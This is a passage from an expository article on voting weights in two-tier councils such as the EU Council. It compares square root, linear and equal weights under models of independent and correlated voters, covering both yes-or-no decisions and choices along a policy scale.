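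A union with one constituency of 25 million and five of 4 million illustrates the difference. Square root weights are 5 and 2, with 8 of 15 votes needed. The large constituency's delegate is decisive in 20 of the 32 ways the other five can vote, and each small constituency's delegate is decisive in 8 of 32. Their power is therefore in the ratio 2.5 to 1, the same as the square roots of their populations. In the table, a citizen's net wins are the proposals on which they get their way minus those on which they don't, per million proposals. Total welfare is the number of winners minus the number of losers, averaged over proposals. With equal weights, a coin toss decides ties.

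| Citizens of a constituency | Weights | Net wins, 25 million | Net wins, 4 million | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Linear | 160 | 0 | 3,989 |
| Independent | Square root | 100 | 100 | 4,488 |
| Independent | Equal | 50 | 125 | 3,740 |
| Always agree | Linear | 1,000,000 | 0 | 25,000,000 |
| Always agree | Square root | 625,000 | 250,000 | 20,625,000 |
| Always agree | Equal | 312,500 | 312,500 | 14,062,500 |

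When citizens are independent, square root weights give both the highest total welfare and perfect equality. When the citizens of each constituency always agree, the total is highest if the constituency of 25 million decides everything, because it has more citizens than all the others combined. Equality reduces that total by 44%. If a constituency's citizens all agree, their delegate always votes as they want, whatever the constituency's size, so each citizen's welfare depends only on the delegate's power. The total also depends on how many citizens each delegate represents.

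Equality alone is a poor guide to the quota. Beisbart and Hartmann measure inequality by the standard deviation of citizens' expected welfare, and in their simulations of the 27-member EU, very high quotas nearly always give the least inequality. Under unanimity, each of 27 independent delegates would be decisive on one proposal in 67 million. Almost nothing would pass, and everyone's expected welfare would be equally close to zero. Beisbart and Hartmann therefore look for rules that do reasonably well on both equality and total welfare. They find that square root weights with a simple majority do so for independent citizens, but they find no comparable rule for perfectly correlated ones.

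### Between independence and perfect correlation

Real constituencies lie between the two cases. Beisbart and Hartmann model this by adding two normally distributed parts to get a citizen's gain. One part is common to the whole constituency and the other is personal. The personal parts average out, so m is proportional to

√(σ_S² + σ_P²/n),

where σ_S is the standard deviation of the common part and σ_P that of the personal part. The common part dominates as soon as σ_S is well above σ_P/√n, which is a thousandth of σ_P in a constituency of one million. For constituencies of 25 million and one million, the formula gives these ratios:

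| σ_S relative to σ_P | Weight ratio for highest total welfare | Power ratio for equal welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 18.0 | 1.39 |
| 1% | 24.9 | 1.005 |
| Perfect correlation | 25 | 1 |

The two ratios always multiply to 25, the ratio of the populations, because one is proportional to nm and the other to 1/m. Any correlation that moves the total-welfare rule towards linear weights therefore moves the equal-welfare rule towards equal power. A common part of 1% moves both almost all the way. Beisbart and Hartmann follow Beisbart and Bovens in treating perfect correlation as the standard case, because the results for independent citizens hold only when the common part is close to zero.

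This conclusion assumes that σ_S does not depend on population. With blocks of fixed size, the common part shrinks as the constituency grows, and both aims again lead to the square root rule.

### If each further win matters less

The two aims conflict because total welfare ignores who gets it. Economists usually assume that an extra unit of a good is worth less to someone who already has a lot. In *Optimal Apportionment* (2013), Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues apply this assumption to voting. In their model, a citizen's utility is an increasing function ψ of how often council decisions match their preference, and each equal increase in that frequency adds less utility than the one before.

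In the model, each constituency has a general opinion, which is yes or no with equal probability and independent of other constituencies. Each citizen shares it with probability μ, which is above one half. Koriyama and colleagues prove that the best rule is a weighted vote with a quota of one half and weights

w = n · ψ′(π),

where π is the frequency with which citizens of the constituency get their way and ψ′ is the utility of a small increase in it. Citizens of larger constituencies succeed at least as often, so ψ′ is no larger for them and weight per person never rises with population. This is degressive proportionality. If ψ is a straight line, the weights are linear for any μ above one half. If the designer cares only about the worst-off citizen, the best rule is one vote per constituency.

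The success frequencies depend on the weights, so a designer has to solve for both together. In the earlier union of one constituency of 25 million and five of 4 million, with perfect agreement inside each, the 25 million always win under linear weights and everybody else wins half the time. If the five small constituencies instead win when all of them oppose the large one, the large constituency's citizens succeed on 31 of 32 proposals and everybody else on 17 of 32. When utility is the square root of the success frequency, this change raises average utility slightly, and the formula gives the large constituency 4.6 times the weight of a small one. With these weights, the five together outvote the large constituency but four do not, so the weights are consistent with the frequencies. The linear rule would give a ratio of 6.25 and the square root rule 2.5.

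Koriyama and colleagues stress that their argument, unlike Penrose's, doesn't depend on citizens being independent, but it does depend on success frequencies differing noticeably. If 51% of citizens share the general opinion, citizens get their way on 51% of proposals when their constituency decides everything and on 50% when it is powerless. With square root utility, the weights then differ from the linear rule by at most 1%. Diminishing returns matter when opinion within constituencies is lopsided, which is also when linear weights produce the most unequal results.

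A second question is whether wins have diminishing value. Koriyama and colleagues derive this assumption from the diminishing value of money. If each decision is worth a dollar to the citizens who get their way, each further win adds less to their utility. They also discuss a counterexample, a series of military sanctions that works only if the council approves several of them, so that later wins are worth more than earlier ones. They respond by treating such linked decisions as one theme and assuming diminishing value across themes. A designer who rejects diminishing value can reach the same weights by placing more importance on the welfare of citizens who seldom get their way.

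### Dependence between constituencies

All of these rules for weights assume that constituencies are independent. If they are not, the best rule may not be a weighted vote, as is also true for the mean majority deficit. Beisbart and Hartmann point out that the best rule could be just a list of every combination of votes and whether each passes the proposal. For 27 members, the list has about 134 million entries. Under such a rule, changing a vote from no to yes could even make a proposal fail, which would give delegates a motive to vote against their preferences.

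Beisbart and Hartmann therefore restrict their search to weighted votes with weights proportional to a power of population and simulate two million proposals for each setting. They add a part to citizens' gains that whole groups of countries share. Its standard deviation is 0.0002 of the personal part if citizens are otherwise independent, and 0.4 of the national part if citizens of a country always agree. For the highest total welfare, the best quota was always one half. The best powers of population were:

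| Pattern of shared interests | Citizens otherwise independent | Citizens of a country always agree |
|---|---|---|
| No dependence between countries | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One group containing every country | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Four largest and the rest, independent groups | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Four largest and the rest, opposed groups | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| West and East, independent groups | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| West and East, opposed groups | 0.78 | 1.00 |

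If citizens are otherwise independent, a mood shared across the whole union hardly changes the square root rule, because the reliability of a delegate's vote as a sign of that mood also grows like √n while the mood is weak. If the citizens of each country always agree, the shared mood moves the best weights well away from the linear rule, as in Kirsch and Toth's model of global and local biases.

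When countries form opposed groups, the best weights are closer to linear. The four largest countries have 54% of the population, but square root weights give them only 34% of the votes. If their interests are opposed to everyone else's, the council does the most good by siding with the larger group of people, which requires weights close to linear.

The powers are approximate. Two groups that always share the same mood are equivalent to one group, but the simulations gave 0.62 for two such groups and 0.66 for a single group, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. Beisbart and Hartmann did not try powers above 1, so the best value for opposed groups could be higher.

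Equal weights are more sensitive to dependence. Beisbart and Hartmann's *Welfarism and the assessment of social decision rules* compared equal, square root and linear weights under simple majority with the EU's rule of the time and the one in the draft Constitution. It treated each country as a unit with an average gain. Dependence between countries left the ranking by total welfare fairly stable. When countries were independent, equal weights gave every citizen the same expected welfare. Under all four patterns of dependence, and over a wide range of strengths, they produced more inequality than the two EU rules. For example, equal weights give the small countries 84% of the votes with 43% of the population, so when those countries share interests, citizens of the large countries are often on the losing side.

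## Equal influence on a choice along a scale

In many council decisions, ministers choose a point on a scale, such as the level of a subsidy, the size of an aid package or the strictness of an emission limit, and can settle on something between two positions. For such choices, equal influence again leads to square root weights if voters are independent. If the voters of each constituency share even a very small common leaning, each delegate's Shapley-Shubik index should instead be proportional to population, for any quota of at least one half.

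### A median of medians

Maaser and Napel (2006), in *Equal Representation in Two-tier Voting Systems*, give each voter an ideal point on a scale, and voters like a policy less the further it lies to either side of that point. Each delegate takes the position of the constituency's median voter, who has equally many local voters on each side. The council adopts the position of its weighted median delegate, the one whose weight brings the total past one half when weights are added in order from one end of the scale. No other policy can win a majority of the weight against that position.

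Suppose the example union is setting a tax rate. The delegates represent 4 million people (favouring 18%), 25 million (20%), 9 million (21%), 16 million (24%) and 1 million (25%). Starting from the lowest rate, the square root weights add up to 2, 7 and then 10 of the 15 votes, so the third delegate is decisive and the rate is 21%. The linear weights add up to 4 and then 29 of the 55 votes, so the second delegate is decisive and the rate is 20%.

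The model leaves open how a constituency arrives at its median position, whether through party competition or bargaining. Kurz and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, the median voter differs from the median citizen if some social groups rarely vote, and that representatives sometimes take positions well away from their district's median.

### A voter's chance of being the median

When the choice lies along a scale, the decisive voter in a constituency is the median voter. If the median voter's ideal point moves slightly, the delegate's position moves by the same amount, while a slight move by anybody else changes nothing. When the number of voters n is odd, exactly one of them is the median. Voters in the same constituency are alike in the model, so each has a 1/n chance of being the median.

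This is much smaller than the 0.8/√n of a yes-or-no vote among independent voters, where many voters can be decisive at once. If one voter switching sides would change the result, everybody on the winning side is decisive, and otherwise nobody is. In a constituency of one million independent voters, the average number of decisive voters per proposal is about 800, compared with exactly one when the choice is along a scale. The figure of 1/n also holds if the voters' ideal points are correlated, as long as the correlation affects all voters in the same way.

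Knowing which voter is the median in a constituency doesn't help predict where the median lies. A voter's influence on the council's policy is therefore D/n, where n is the number of voters in the constituency and D is the chance that its delegate is the council's weighted median. Voters in different constituencies have equal influence only if D is proportional to n.

Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015) derive the same condition in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* by considering the effect of a voter staying at home. Each voter who takes part moves the local median slightly. If the ideal points of a constituency's n voters are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected median moves to the right by 1/(2(n + 1)) when one left-wing voter stays at home. Doubling the population roughly halves this shift, so for equal influence the delegate must be decisive twice as often.

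### Weight times density

D is hard to calculate because it depends on both the weights and where the delegates' positions tend to fall, and medians of large groups vary less than medians of small ones. Maaser and Napel doubted that there was a usable formula and relied on simulations. In 2009 they gave a heuristic argument for a formula, and Kurz and colleagues later proved a general theorem.

Let M be the median of the distribution that every voter's ideal point follows, and let fᵢ(M) be the probability density of delegate i's position at M. This density measures how often the delegate stands very close to the centre. If the council decides by simple majority and its membership grows, then

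Dᵢ/Dⱼ → wᵢfᵢ(M) / (wⱼfⱼ(M)).

A delegate's chance of being decisive is thus proportional to voting weight times density at the common median.

Kurz and colleagues' proof uses a narrow window around M. With m delegates, the weighted median typically lies within a distance of order 1/√m from M. The window extends slightly further, m^(−3/8) to each side, so it almost certainly contains the decisive delegate. Each delegate's density hardly changes across such a narrow window, so all orders of the delegates inside it are almost equally likely. Their chances of being decisive are therefore approximately their Shapley-Shubik indices in a smaller vote among themselves. Abraham Neyman proved in 1982 that these indices become proportional to weight as the number of delegates in the window grows. A delegate's chance of being inside the window is approximately proportional to fᵢ(M). Its overall chance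 of being decisive therefore becomes proportional to its weight times fᵢ(M) as m grows.

The theorem requires the densities to be positive and smooth near M, and no delegate may keep a fixed share of the total weight as the council grows. There must also be a limited number of delegate types, each keeping a share of the seats. Without this condition, the ratio may not converge. For example, if one delegate has one vote and all others have two, the delegate with one vote has the same power as the others when the membership is odd and none when it is even.

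Combined with the condition that D be proportional to n, the theorem gives the weights for equal influence:

wᵢ ∝ nᵢ/fᵢ(M).

### How independent voters lead back to the square root

The density of a median follows from the margin. Count voters whose ideal point is above M as yes votes and those below as no votes, and let S be the margin. Let g(M) be the density of individual ideal points at M, so that a short stretch of length x next to M contains about n·g(M)·x voters. If S is positive, the local median lies above M, at the point where the dividing line has moved past S/2 voters. The distance is therefore about

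S / (2n·g(M)).

For independent voters, S has a standard deviation of √n, so the median's standard deviation is 1/(2g(M)√n). The median is approximately normal, and a normal density at its centre is inversely proportional to its standard deviation. This gives

f(M) ≈ √(2/π)·g(M)·√n ≈ 0.8·g(M)·√n.

If one constituency is four times as large as another, its delegate is at the centre twice as often and, with equal weights, would be decisive twice as often. Equal influence requires them to be decisive four times as often, so the delegate's weight should be twice as large. In general, weights should be proportional to n/√n = √n, where n is the constituency's size.

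Penrose's rule also gives the larger constituency's delegate twice the power, but for different reasons:

| Independent voters, large council | Yes-or-no vote | Choice along a scale |
|---|---|---|
| Voter's chance of being decisive at home | 0.8/√n | 1/n |
| Delegate's chance of being decisive, with weight w | proportional to w | proportional to w√n |
| Voter's influence on the council | proportional to w/√n | proportional to w/√n |

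In a yes-or-no vote, voters in large constituencies are at a mild disadvantage, and their delegates have no advantage beyond weight, since every delegate is as likely to vote yes as no. When the choice is along a scale, the voters' disadvantage is more severe, but their delegate's central position partly makes up for it.

The two calculations agree because in both, a delegate's power or weight should be proportional to the margin's standard deviation, provided the margin is roughly normal. This is because a larger typical margin makes a tie less likely in a yes-or-no vote, and on a scale it means the median tends to fall further from the centre. The agreement doesn't extend to decisions with more than two but finitely many options, which Kurz and colleagues examined. As options are added, the voters' disadvantage and the delegate's advantage grow at different rates, so the best exponent of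 population can be above or below one half.

The theorem concerns very large councils, but simulations show that the square root rule also works well in moderately large ones. Maaser and Napel drew constituency sizes at random between 0.5 and 99.5 million and searched for the best exponent in steps of 0.01. With 15 to 50 constituencies, it was always between 0.48 and 0.50. With ten constituencies, one set of sizes gave 0.39 and another gave zero, which means equal weights. Results were also erratic when constituencies were similar in size, because a little extra weight often doesn't help a delegate form any additional majority. With 100 such constituencies, the best exponent was 0.5. A search in steps of 0.1 also gave 0.5 for the populations of the 25 EU members at the time and for the US Electoral College.

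In *More on Equal Representation in Two-Tier Voting Systems*, Maaser and Napel (2009) compared voting weights in 30 random councils of 15 delegates. Weights that made delegates' voting power proportional to √n, by either the Penrose-Banzhaf measure or the Shapley-Shubik index, did significantly better than weights that were themselves proportional to √n. Neither measure was clearly better, and with 30 delegates the advantage over square root weights was no longer clear.

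### A shock to the whole constituency

When voters' preferences are independent, delegates who represent large populations have almost nothing to disagree about. If ideal tax rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the median ideal rate of one million independent voters has a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, and for 25 million voters it is 0.01. The delegates of the example union would nearly always be within 0.1 percentage points of 50%. Maaser and Napel ask why such a union would want a council instead of a single decision-maker.

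Independence also implies that delegates of large constituencies should hold more central positions than those of small ones. Kurz and colleagues know of no systematic evidence for or against this prediction.

To allow for correlation, they treat each voter's ideal point as the sum of a common part and an independent personal part, as Beisbart and Hartmann do for a citizen's gain. The common part is a shock to the whole constituency, such as a local recession that makes people there favour more spending. The shocks are independent across constituencies and follow the same distribution, so voters in every constituency still have the same prospects before an issue arises.

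Let σ_S and σ_P again be the standard deviations of the common and the personal part. If both are normal, the variance of the local median is approximately

σ_S² + πσ_P²/(2n).

Only the second term shrinks as the population grows. The weight needed for equal influence in a large council is n/f(M), which is now proportional to

n·√(σ_S² + πσ_P²/(2n)).

Relative to a constituency of one million, the formula gives these weights:

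| σ_S relative to σ_P | Weight for 4 million | Weight for 25 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.1% | 2.9 | 16.1 |
| 1% | 3.98 | 24.8 |
| Much larger | 4 | 25 |

A shock with a standard deviation of only 1% of that of personal differences makes the weights almost linear.

The transition from square root to linear is almost the same as for a yes-or-no vote with a shared mood. The formula is proportional to √(n(1 + cn)), where c = 2σ_S²/(πσ_P²). For small shocks, c is the correlation between two neighbours' answers to whether the policy should be above M, so this is the same factor that determined the power needed when the mood was normally distributed.

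As in the earlier models, square root weights remain right if the variance of the shock is inversely proportional to population.

### From equal orders to the Shapley-Shubik index

Once the shock is clearly larger than the sampling variation of the local medians, the whole distribution of a delegate's position, not only its density at M, is nearly the same for every constituency. Kurz and colleagues illustrate this with two constituencies, one four times as large as the other, and a uniform shock that extends six standard deviations of the smaller one's median in each direction. The two delegates' distributions are then almost indistinguishable, except near the ends. If the smaller constituency has one million voters, this shock has a standard deviation of only 0.4% of σ_P.

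If all delegates' positions are drawn independently from the same distribution, every order of the delegates along the scale is equally likely. A delegate's chance of being decisive is therefore its Shapley-Shubik index, the share of orders in which adding that delegate's weight brings the running total past the quota.

Kurz and colleagues prove this as a limit. They multiply all shocks by a factor t and write each delegate's position as tμᵢ + eᵢ, where μᵢ is the shock and eᵢ is the median of the personal parts. The order of two delegates can differ from the order of their shocks only if the gap between the shocks, t|μᵢ − μⱼ|, is smaller than the combined size of eᵢ and eⱼ. For large t, the chance that some gap is smaller than 4t^(1/3) is at most a constant times t^(−2/3). Chebyshev's inequality gives a bound of the same form for the chance that some eᵢ is larger than 2t^(1/3). Both chances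 go to zero as t grows, so the delegates almost certainly stand in the same order as their shocks. The shocks are independent and identically distributed, so all their orders are equally likely.

The proof holds for a council of any fixed size, with any weights and any quota of at least one half. Delegates need not hold their constituency's median position. A delegate could instead follow a few local notables, although ordinary voters would then no longer each have a 1/n chance of determining the delegate's position. In reality the shocks do not grow, but a large population has the same effect because it shrinks eᵢ.

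Equal influence requires D to be proportional to n, and D is now the Shapley-Shubik index. Each delegate's index should therefore be proportional to the constituency's population, which Kurz and colleagues call the linear Shapley rule. Like Penrose's rule, it is a rule for power, and the difference from linear weights is large in the example union:

| Population (millions) | Share of population | Index under linear weights | Index under square root weights |
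|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 0% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 7.3% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| 9 | 16.4% | 16.7% | 23.3% |
| 16 | 29.1% | 16.7% | 23.3% |
| 25 | 45.5% | 50.0% | 40.0% |

Under simple majority, the index deviates from the population shares by a total of 28 percentage points with linear weights and 24 with square root weights. Weights of 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1, from the largest constituency to the smallest, reduce the total to 19 when a decision needs 9 of the 16 votes. These weights are much closer to the square root weights than to the linear ones, although they are meant to make the index proportional to population. In a council of five, weights proportional to population can therefore follow the linear Shapley rule poorly. In large councils the index is usually close to the share of weight, as the limit theorem for voting power would suggest, and Kurz and colleagues consider weights proportional to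 population a good practical default there.

### Quotas above one half

With a quota above one half, there is usually a range of policies that no coalition large enough to meet the quota wants to change, so the model needs another definition of the decisive delegate. Kurz and colleagues assume that the existing policy lies far to one side and that all delegates want to move it in the same direction. A coalition forms around the delegate who wants the most change, and the others join in decreasing order of how much change they want. The delegate who completes the quota is decisive, and the council adopts that delegate's position. Kurz and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weaker sense of "decisive" than under simple majority.

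For independent voters, a higher quota undermines the square root rule. The decisive position moves away from the centre, where delegates of large constituencies spend most of their time. If one constituency is four times as large as another, its delegate is less likely than the other to stand at any point more than about 0.7 standard deviations from M, measured by the smaller constituency's median. Large constituencies therefore need more weight as the quota rises. Maaser and Napel's 2009 simulations for 30 constituencies of widely varying size gave the following best exponents:

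| Quota | Best exponent of population |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.49 |
| 60% | 0.52 |
| 70% | 0.62 |
| 80% | 0.80 |

Even the best exponent equalises influence less well at high quotas. With a quota of 70% and the populations of the 27 EU members in 2007, it made Malta's delegate decisive 25% less often than equal influence requires and Germany's 7% less often.

The effect matters for the Nice weights, which the EU used. Maaser and Napel found in 2006 that with a quota of 50%, these weights would have come close to giving independent voters equal influence, except in Germany, Spain and Poland. At the actual quota of 72.2%, the delegates of Germany, France, Britain and Italy were each decisive less often than equal influence requires.

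When the shock is large enough, the quota no longer changes the rule. The delegates' distributions are then alike away from the centre as well, so it doesn't matter where on the scale the decisive delegate stands. The weights that make the Shapley-Shubik index proportional to population still depend on the quota, because the index does.

### How small a shock is enough

Kurz and colleagues tested the linear Shapley rule on the populations of the 28 EU members. They spread the personal parts evenly over a scale of length 1 and drew the shocks from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.0001 times t. For each t, they compared weights proportional to population with weights chosen to bring the Shapley index as close as possible to the population shares. They used a quota of one half and one of 74%, which is the share of votes that the Nice Treaty required (260 of 352). They measured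 inequality by adding up how far each citizen's influence was from an equal share.

At both quotas, the linear Shapley rule came closer to equal influence than population weights did for every size of shock. Its advantage was larger at the 74% quota, where weight and power differ more. The remaining inequality fell quickly as t rose and was close to zero by about t = 10.

At t = 10, the shock has a standard deviation of 0.001, a thousandth of the scale. The correlation between the ideal points of two voters from the same country is about 0.000012. A typical shock moves the share of voters above the midpoint by about 0.1 percentage points, a tenth as much as the mild mood in the earlier sections.

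Such a small shock is enough because national medians vary so little without it. If voters are independent, the standard deviation of the median on the same scale is about 0.0008 in Malta and about 0.00006 in Germany. A shock of 0.001 is slightly larger than the variation in the smallest member's median and far larger than the variation in the medians of the members where most EU citizens live.

Maaser and Napel's 2009 simulations show the transition for weights proportional to a power of population. They used the populations of 27 EU members and a simple majority.

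| Standard deviation of the shock | Best exponent of population |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | about 0.5 |
| 0.00005 | 0.58 |
| 0.001 | 0.94 |

The exponent stays slightly below one because weight and power are not exactly proportional even in a council of 27. Kurz and colleagues found that the best exponent reaches one for both the EU and the US states when they applied it to the Shapley-Shubik index instead of the weights.

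These results changed Maaser and Napel's assessment of the square root rule. In 2006 they called it "a simple and trustworthy norm". The abstract of the final version of the theorem paper, *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, *Journal of Political Economy*, 2017), calls the square root result "fragile". The paper doesn't recommend a particular rule for the EU Council, but it treats independence as the assumption that needs special justification. It mentions the option of using different weights for different subjects. Square root weights might suit competition policy, where differences between countries are small or unstable, and linear weights might suit agriculture or fisheries, where countries differ in farmland and access to the sea.

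### Other arguments for a linear index

The political scientist William Riker and Lloyd Shapley had already proposed making each representative's Shapley-Shubik index proportional to the constituency's population in 1968. They considered representatives who act as trustees for all their constituents, including those who voted for the losing side. If constituents share their representative's power equally, citizens of different constituencies have equal shares only when that power is proportional to population. Riker and Shapley assumed this equal division, whereas Kurz and colleagues derive it from each voter's equal chance of being the constituency's median voter.

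Annick Laruelle and Federico Valenciano reached the same rule through a bargaining model, in which delegates negotiate over many possible agreements and any winning coalition can enact one. They call a voting rule neutral if every citizen is indifferent between bargaining in person with the whole union and leaving it to a delegate. If the Shapley-Shubik index measures bargaining power, a neutral rule gives each delegate an index proportional to the population of their constituency. This argument relies on the index being the right measure of bargaining power and on all citizens of a constituency being in the same bargaining position, but not on medians or shocks.

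A linear index can be right even for independent voters if larger constituencies contain a wider range of opinion. If the variance of individual ideal points is proportional to population, the wider spread of opinion in large constituencies exactly offsets their larger number of voters, and their medians vary as much as those of small ones. All delegates' positions then follow the same distribution, so equal influence requires the linear Shapley rule. Maaser and Napel mention this case in 2009 but find it unconvincing, since preferences in a small society can be as varied as in a large one.

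## Closeness to the median voter and welfare on a scale

The equal-influence rules do not account for how well the council's policies suit the population. Maaser and Napel studied this with the same model, in which each delegate takes the position of the local median voter and the council adopts the delegates' weighted median. For independent voters, the best weights again follow the square root of population. Under very strong correlation, the best weights become linear in population if citizens' losses grow in proportion to their distance from the policy, but stay close to the square root if losses grow with the square of that distance.

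### The median and the mean as targets

If all citizens of the union voted on a policy directly, the position of the median voter in the whole population would win. In *A note on the direct democracy deficit in two-tier voting*, Maaser and Napel (2012) look for the weights that bring the council's policy closest to this position on average. The expected distance between the two is the direct democracy deficit, the counterpart for policies on a scale of the mean majority deficit for yes-or-no votes. Square root weights do better than linear weights if all ideal points are independent. Linear weights minimise the deficit only if citizens differ sufficiently more between constituencies than within them.

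In *The Mean Voter, the Median Voter, and Welfare-maximizing Voting Weights*, Maaser and Napel instead look for the weights that maximize total welfare, and they consider two ways citizens might value policies. A policy four points from a citizen's ideal point is twice as bad as one two points away if losses are linear, and four times as bad if they are quadratic. Citizens with linear losses are risk-neutral, so a certain miss of two points is just as bad for them as an equal chance of missing by zero or four, while citizens with quadratic losses prefer the certain miss.

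With linear losses, a small move to the right helps everybody to the right of the policy and hurts everybody to the left by the same amount. Such moves raise total welfare as long as more people are on the right, so the best policy is the population median. With quadratic losses, a small move matters more to people who are further away. The best policy is therefore the mean of all ideal points, where the total distances on the two sides are equal.

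The tax example from the previous section shows the difference. Suppose everybody within each constituency wants the same tax rate, and 4 million people want 18%, 25 million want 20%, 9 million 21%, 16 million 24% and 1 million 25%. The table gives total losses in millions of people times percentage points, with the percentage points squared in the last column.

| Tax rate | How it arises | Total distance | Total squared distance |
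|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Linear weights; population median | 86 | 306 |
| 21% | Square root weights | 89 | 221 |
| 21.3% | Population mean | 95 | 217 |

The distribution is skewed to the right, because the largest constituency wants a low rate while a sizeable minority wants a much higher one. Linear weights give exactly the population median, but the median does not depend on how far away the 16 million are. Square root weights give a rate closer to the mean. If losses are linear, total distance is 3% higher under square root weights than under linear weights. If losses are quadratic, the total loss is 38% higher under linear weights.

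The mirror image of this distribution gives the same comparison, with the mean below the median. Maaser and Napel illustrate this with one random draw of national positions for the 27 EU members, which is also skewed to the right. In that draw, weights proportional to population to the power 0.71 bring the council closest to the mean. When national positions are roughly symmetric, linear weights have no advantage that could make up for these losses, so Maaser and Napel conclude that they cannot be best on average.

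### Why the council doesn't simply average

If a neutral official averaged the delegates' positions, weighted by population, the result in this example would be exactly the mean. But delegates who know their positions will be averaged have a reason to exaggerate. The delegate of the 16 million could raise the average from 21.3% to 23.0% by asking for 30% instead of 24%. The same exaggeration would not change a weighted median, because the delegate's position is already above it. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) includes a proof that the rule with the smallest total squared distance always gives someone a reason to misreport, unless one voter has all the weight.

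Maaser and Napel therefore keep the weighted median and look for the weights that bring it closest to the target.

### The simulations

They found no general formula for the best weights, so they used simulations. Each constituency gets the weight nᵃ, where n is its population. They tried every a from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Most of the simulated unions have 25 constituencies, enough to avoid the erratic results of very small councils. For each union, they drew a million sets of ideal points and recorded which a gave the highest average welfare.

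To add correlation, they again gave each constituency a common shock that shifts all its ideal points. The strength of the correlation is the standard deviation of these shifts divided by that of the personal differences within a constituency. The table gives the range of the best a across five unions for each distribution of constituency sizes.

| Constituency sizes | Independent, linear losses | Independent, quadratic losses | Ratio 8, linear losses | Ratio 8, quadratic losses | Unanimous constituencies, quadratic losses |
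|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 1,000 to 3,000 | 0.51–0.53 | 0.48–0.53 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.48–0.53 | 0.49–0.55 |
| Normal, mean 2,000, s.d. 200 | 0.43–0.65 | 0.44–0.65 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.47–0.65 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Normal, mean 2,000, s.d. 400 | 0.47–0.52 | 0.46–0.53 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.47–0.54 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Pareto (a few large, many small) | 0.52–0.53 | 0.51–0.53 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.55–0.68 | 0.55–0.68 |

With unanimous constituencies and linear losses, the best a was 1.00 in all 20 unions. This follows from the model, because in that case the population-weighted median of the delegates is the population median on every issue.

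For independent voters, the ranges are widest in unions whose constituencies are nearly equal in size, where the choice of a makes little difference. With constituencies of 1,600 and 2,400 voters, the larger one gets 1.19 times the weight of the smaller if a is 0.43 and 1.30 times if a is 0.65. Maaser and Napel note that they usually cannot distinguish the best a from neighbouring values in their simulations, although they can distinguish 0.5 from 1.

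### Independent voters

Maaser and Napel offer what they call a crude argument for square root weights. Each of the union's N independent voters is equally likely to be the population median, so a constituency contains that voter with a probability equal to its share of the population. Square root weights give its delegate about the same probability of being decisive, as the previous section showed. Matching these probabilities doesn't show that the council's decision is as close as possible to the median.

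An approximation for large councils does show this. Let M and fᵢ(M) again be the common median and delegate i's density there, and let dᵢ be +1 if the delegate stands above M and −1 if below. At M, the weight above exceeds the weight below by Σwᵢdᵢ. Moving up by a short distance x reduces this difference by about 2xΣwᵢfᵢ(M), so the council's decision lies at

x ≈ Σwᵢdᵢ / (2Σwᵢfᵢ(M)).

The population median T lies at about S/(2N·g(M)), where S is the whole union's margin at M and g is again the density of individual ideal points. For independent voters, fᵢ(M) is about 0.8·g(M)√nᵢ, and the expected squared distance between the two becomes

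E[(x − T)²] ≈ [(π/2)·NΣwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ√nᵢ)² − 1] / (4N·g(M)²).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the fraction NΣwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ√nᵢ)² is at least 1, and it equals 1 when the weights wᵢ are proportional to √nᵢ. If the distribution of ideal points is symmetric, replacing the population median with the mean changes only the terms that don't depend on the weights. Square root weights are therefore best whether losses are measured from the median or the mean.

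The choice of weights barely affects welfare here. With 25 constituencies of 1,000 to 3,000 voters each and ideal points spread evenly over a scale of length 1, linear weights raise the expected squared distance between the council's decision and the population median by about 5% compared with square root weights. The distances of all 50,000 or so voters from the median add up to about 12,500. Their total distance from the council's decision is larger by about 0.14 with square root weights and 0.15 with linear ones.

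### Why the exponent stays near one half with quadratic losses

Now suppose that every constituency is unanimous and that its position is drawn from the same symmetric distribution, with density h at the centre and an average distance from the centre of e. The target is the population mean, Σpᵢμᵢ, where pᵢ is a constituency's share of the population and μᵢ its position. In a council of m delegates, the same approximation gives the best share of the weight as

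θpᵢ + (1 − θ)/m, with θ = 2he.

For positions spread evenly over an interval, as in the simulations, θ is one half, so the best weight is halfway between the linear rule and one vote each. Concentrating weight on the largest constituencies makes the decision depend more on the people whose positions dominate the mean, but it lets a single outlying delegate determine the policy more often. Linear weights give the largest constituencies too much weight and equal weights give them too little. By this approximation, the policy's expected squared distance from the mean is the same under both.

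This rule gives weights close to those of a square root rule when constituencies are similar in size. A constituency with twice the average population gets 1.5 times the average weight, compared with 1.41 under a square root rule. One with ten times the average population gets 5.5 times the average weight, compared with 3.2. This difference explains why the best a is higher for the Pareto unions, in which a few constituencies are far larger than average.

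It also fits a weaker pattern that Maaser and Napel found in 52 unions with unanimous constituencies whose sizes were uniformly or normally distributed. As sizes became more spread out, the best a fell from about 0.53 to 0.47. The constant gives the smallest constituencies more weight than a square root rule does, so a lower a fits better when more constituencies are very small.

Because θ depends on the distribution of positions, the exception does too. For normally distributed positions, θ is 2/π, or about 0.64, which is closer to the linear rule. For a double exponential distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, θ is 1 and the linear rule is best even with quadratic losses. Maaser and Napel drew the positions only from uniform distributions.

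### How strong the correlation must be

A common shock of a thousandth of the scale was enough to produce the linear rule when the goal was equal influence, but far more correlation is needed when the goal is closeness to the population median. If constituencies differ by much less than the people inside them, a shift of μᵢ in constituency i moves about nᵢg(M)μᵢ voters across the centre, so the population median moves by the population-weighted average of all the shifts. The median then behaves like a mean of national positions, and the weights for linear losses are the same as for quadratic losses.

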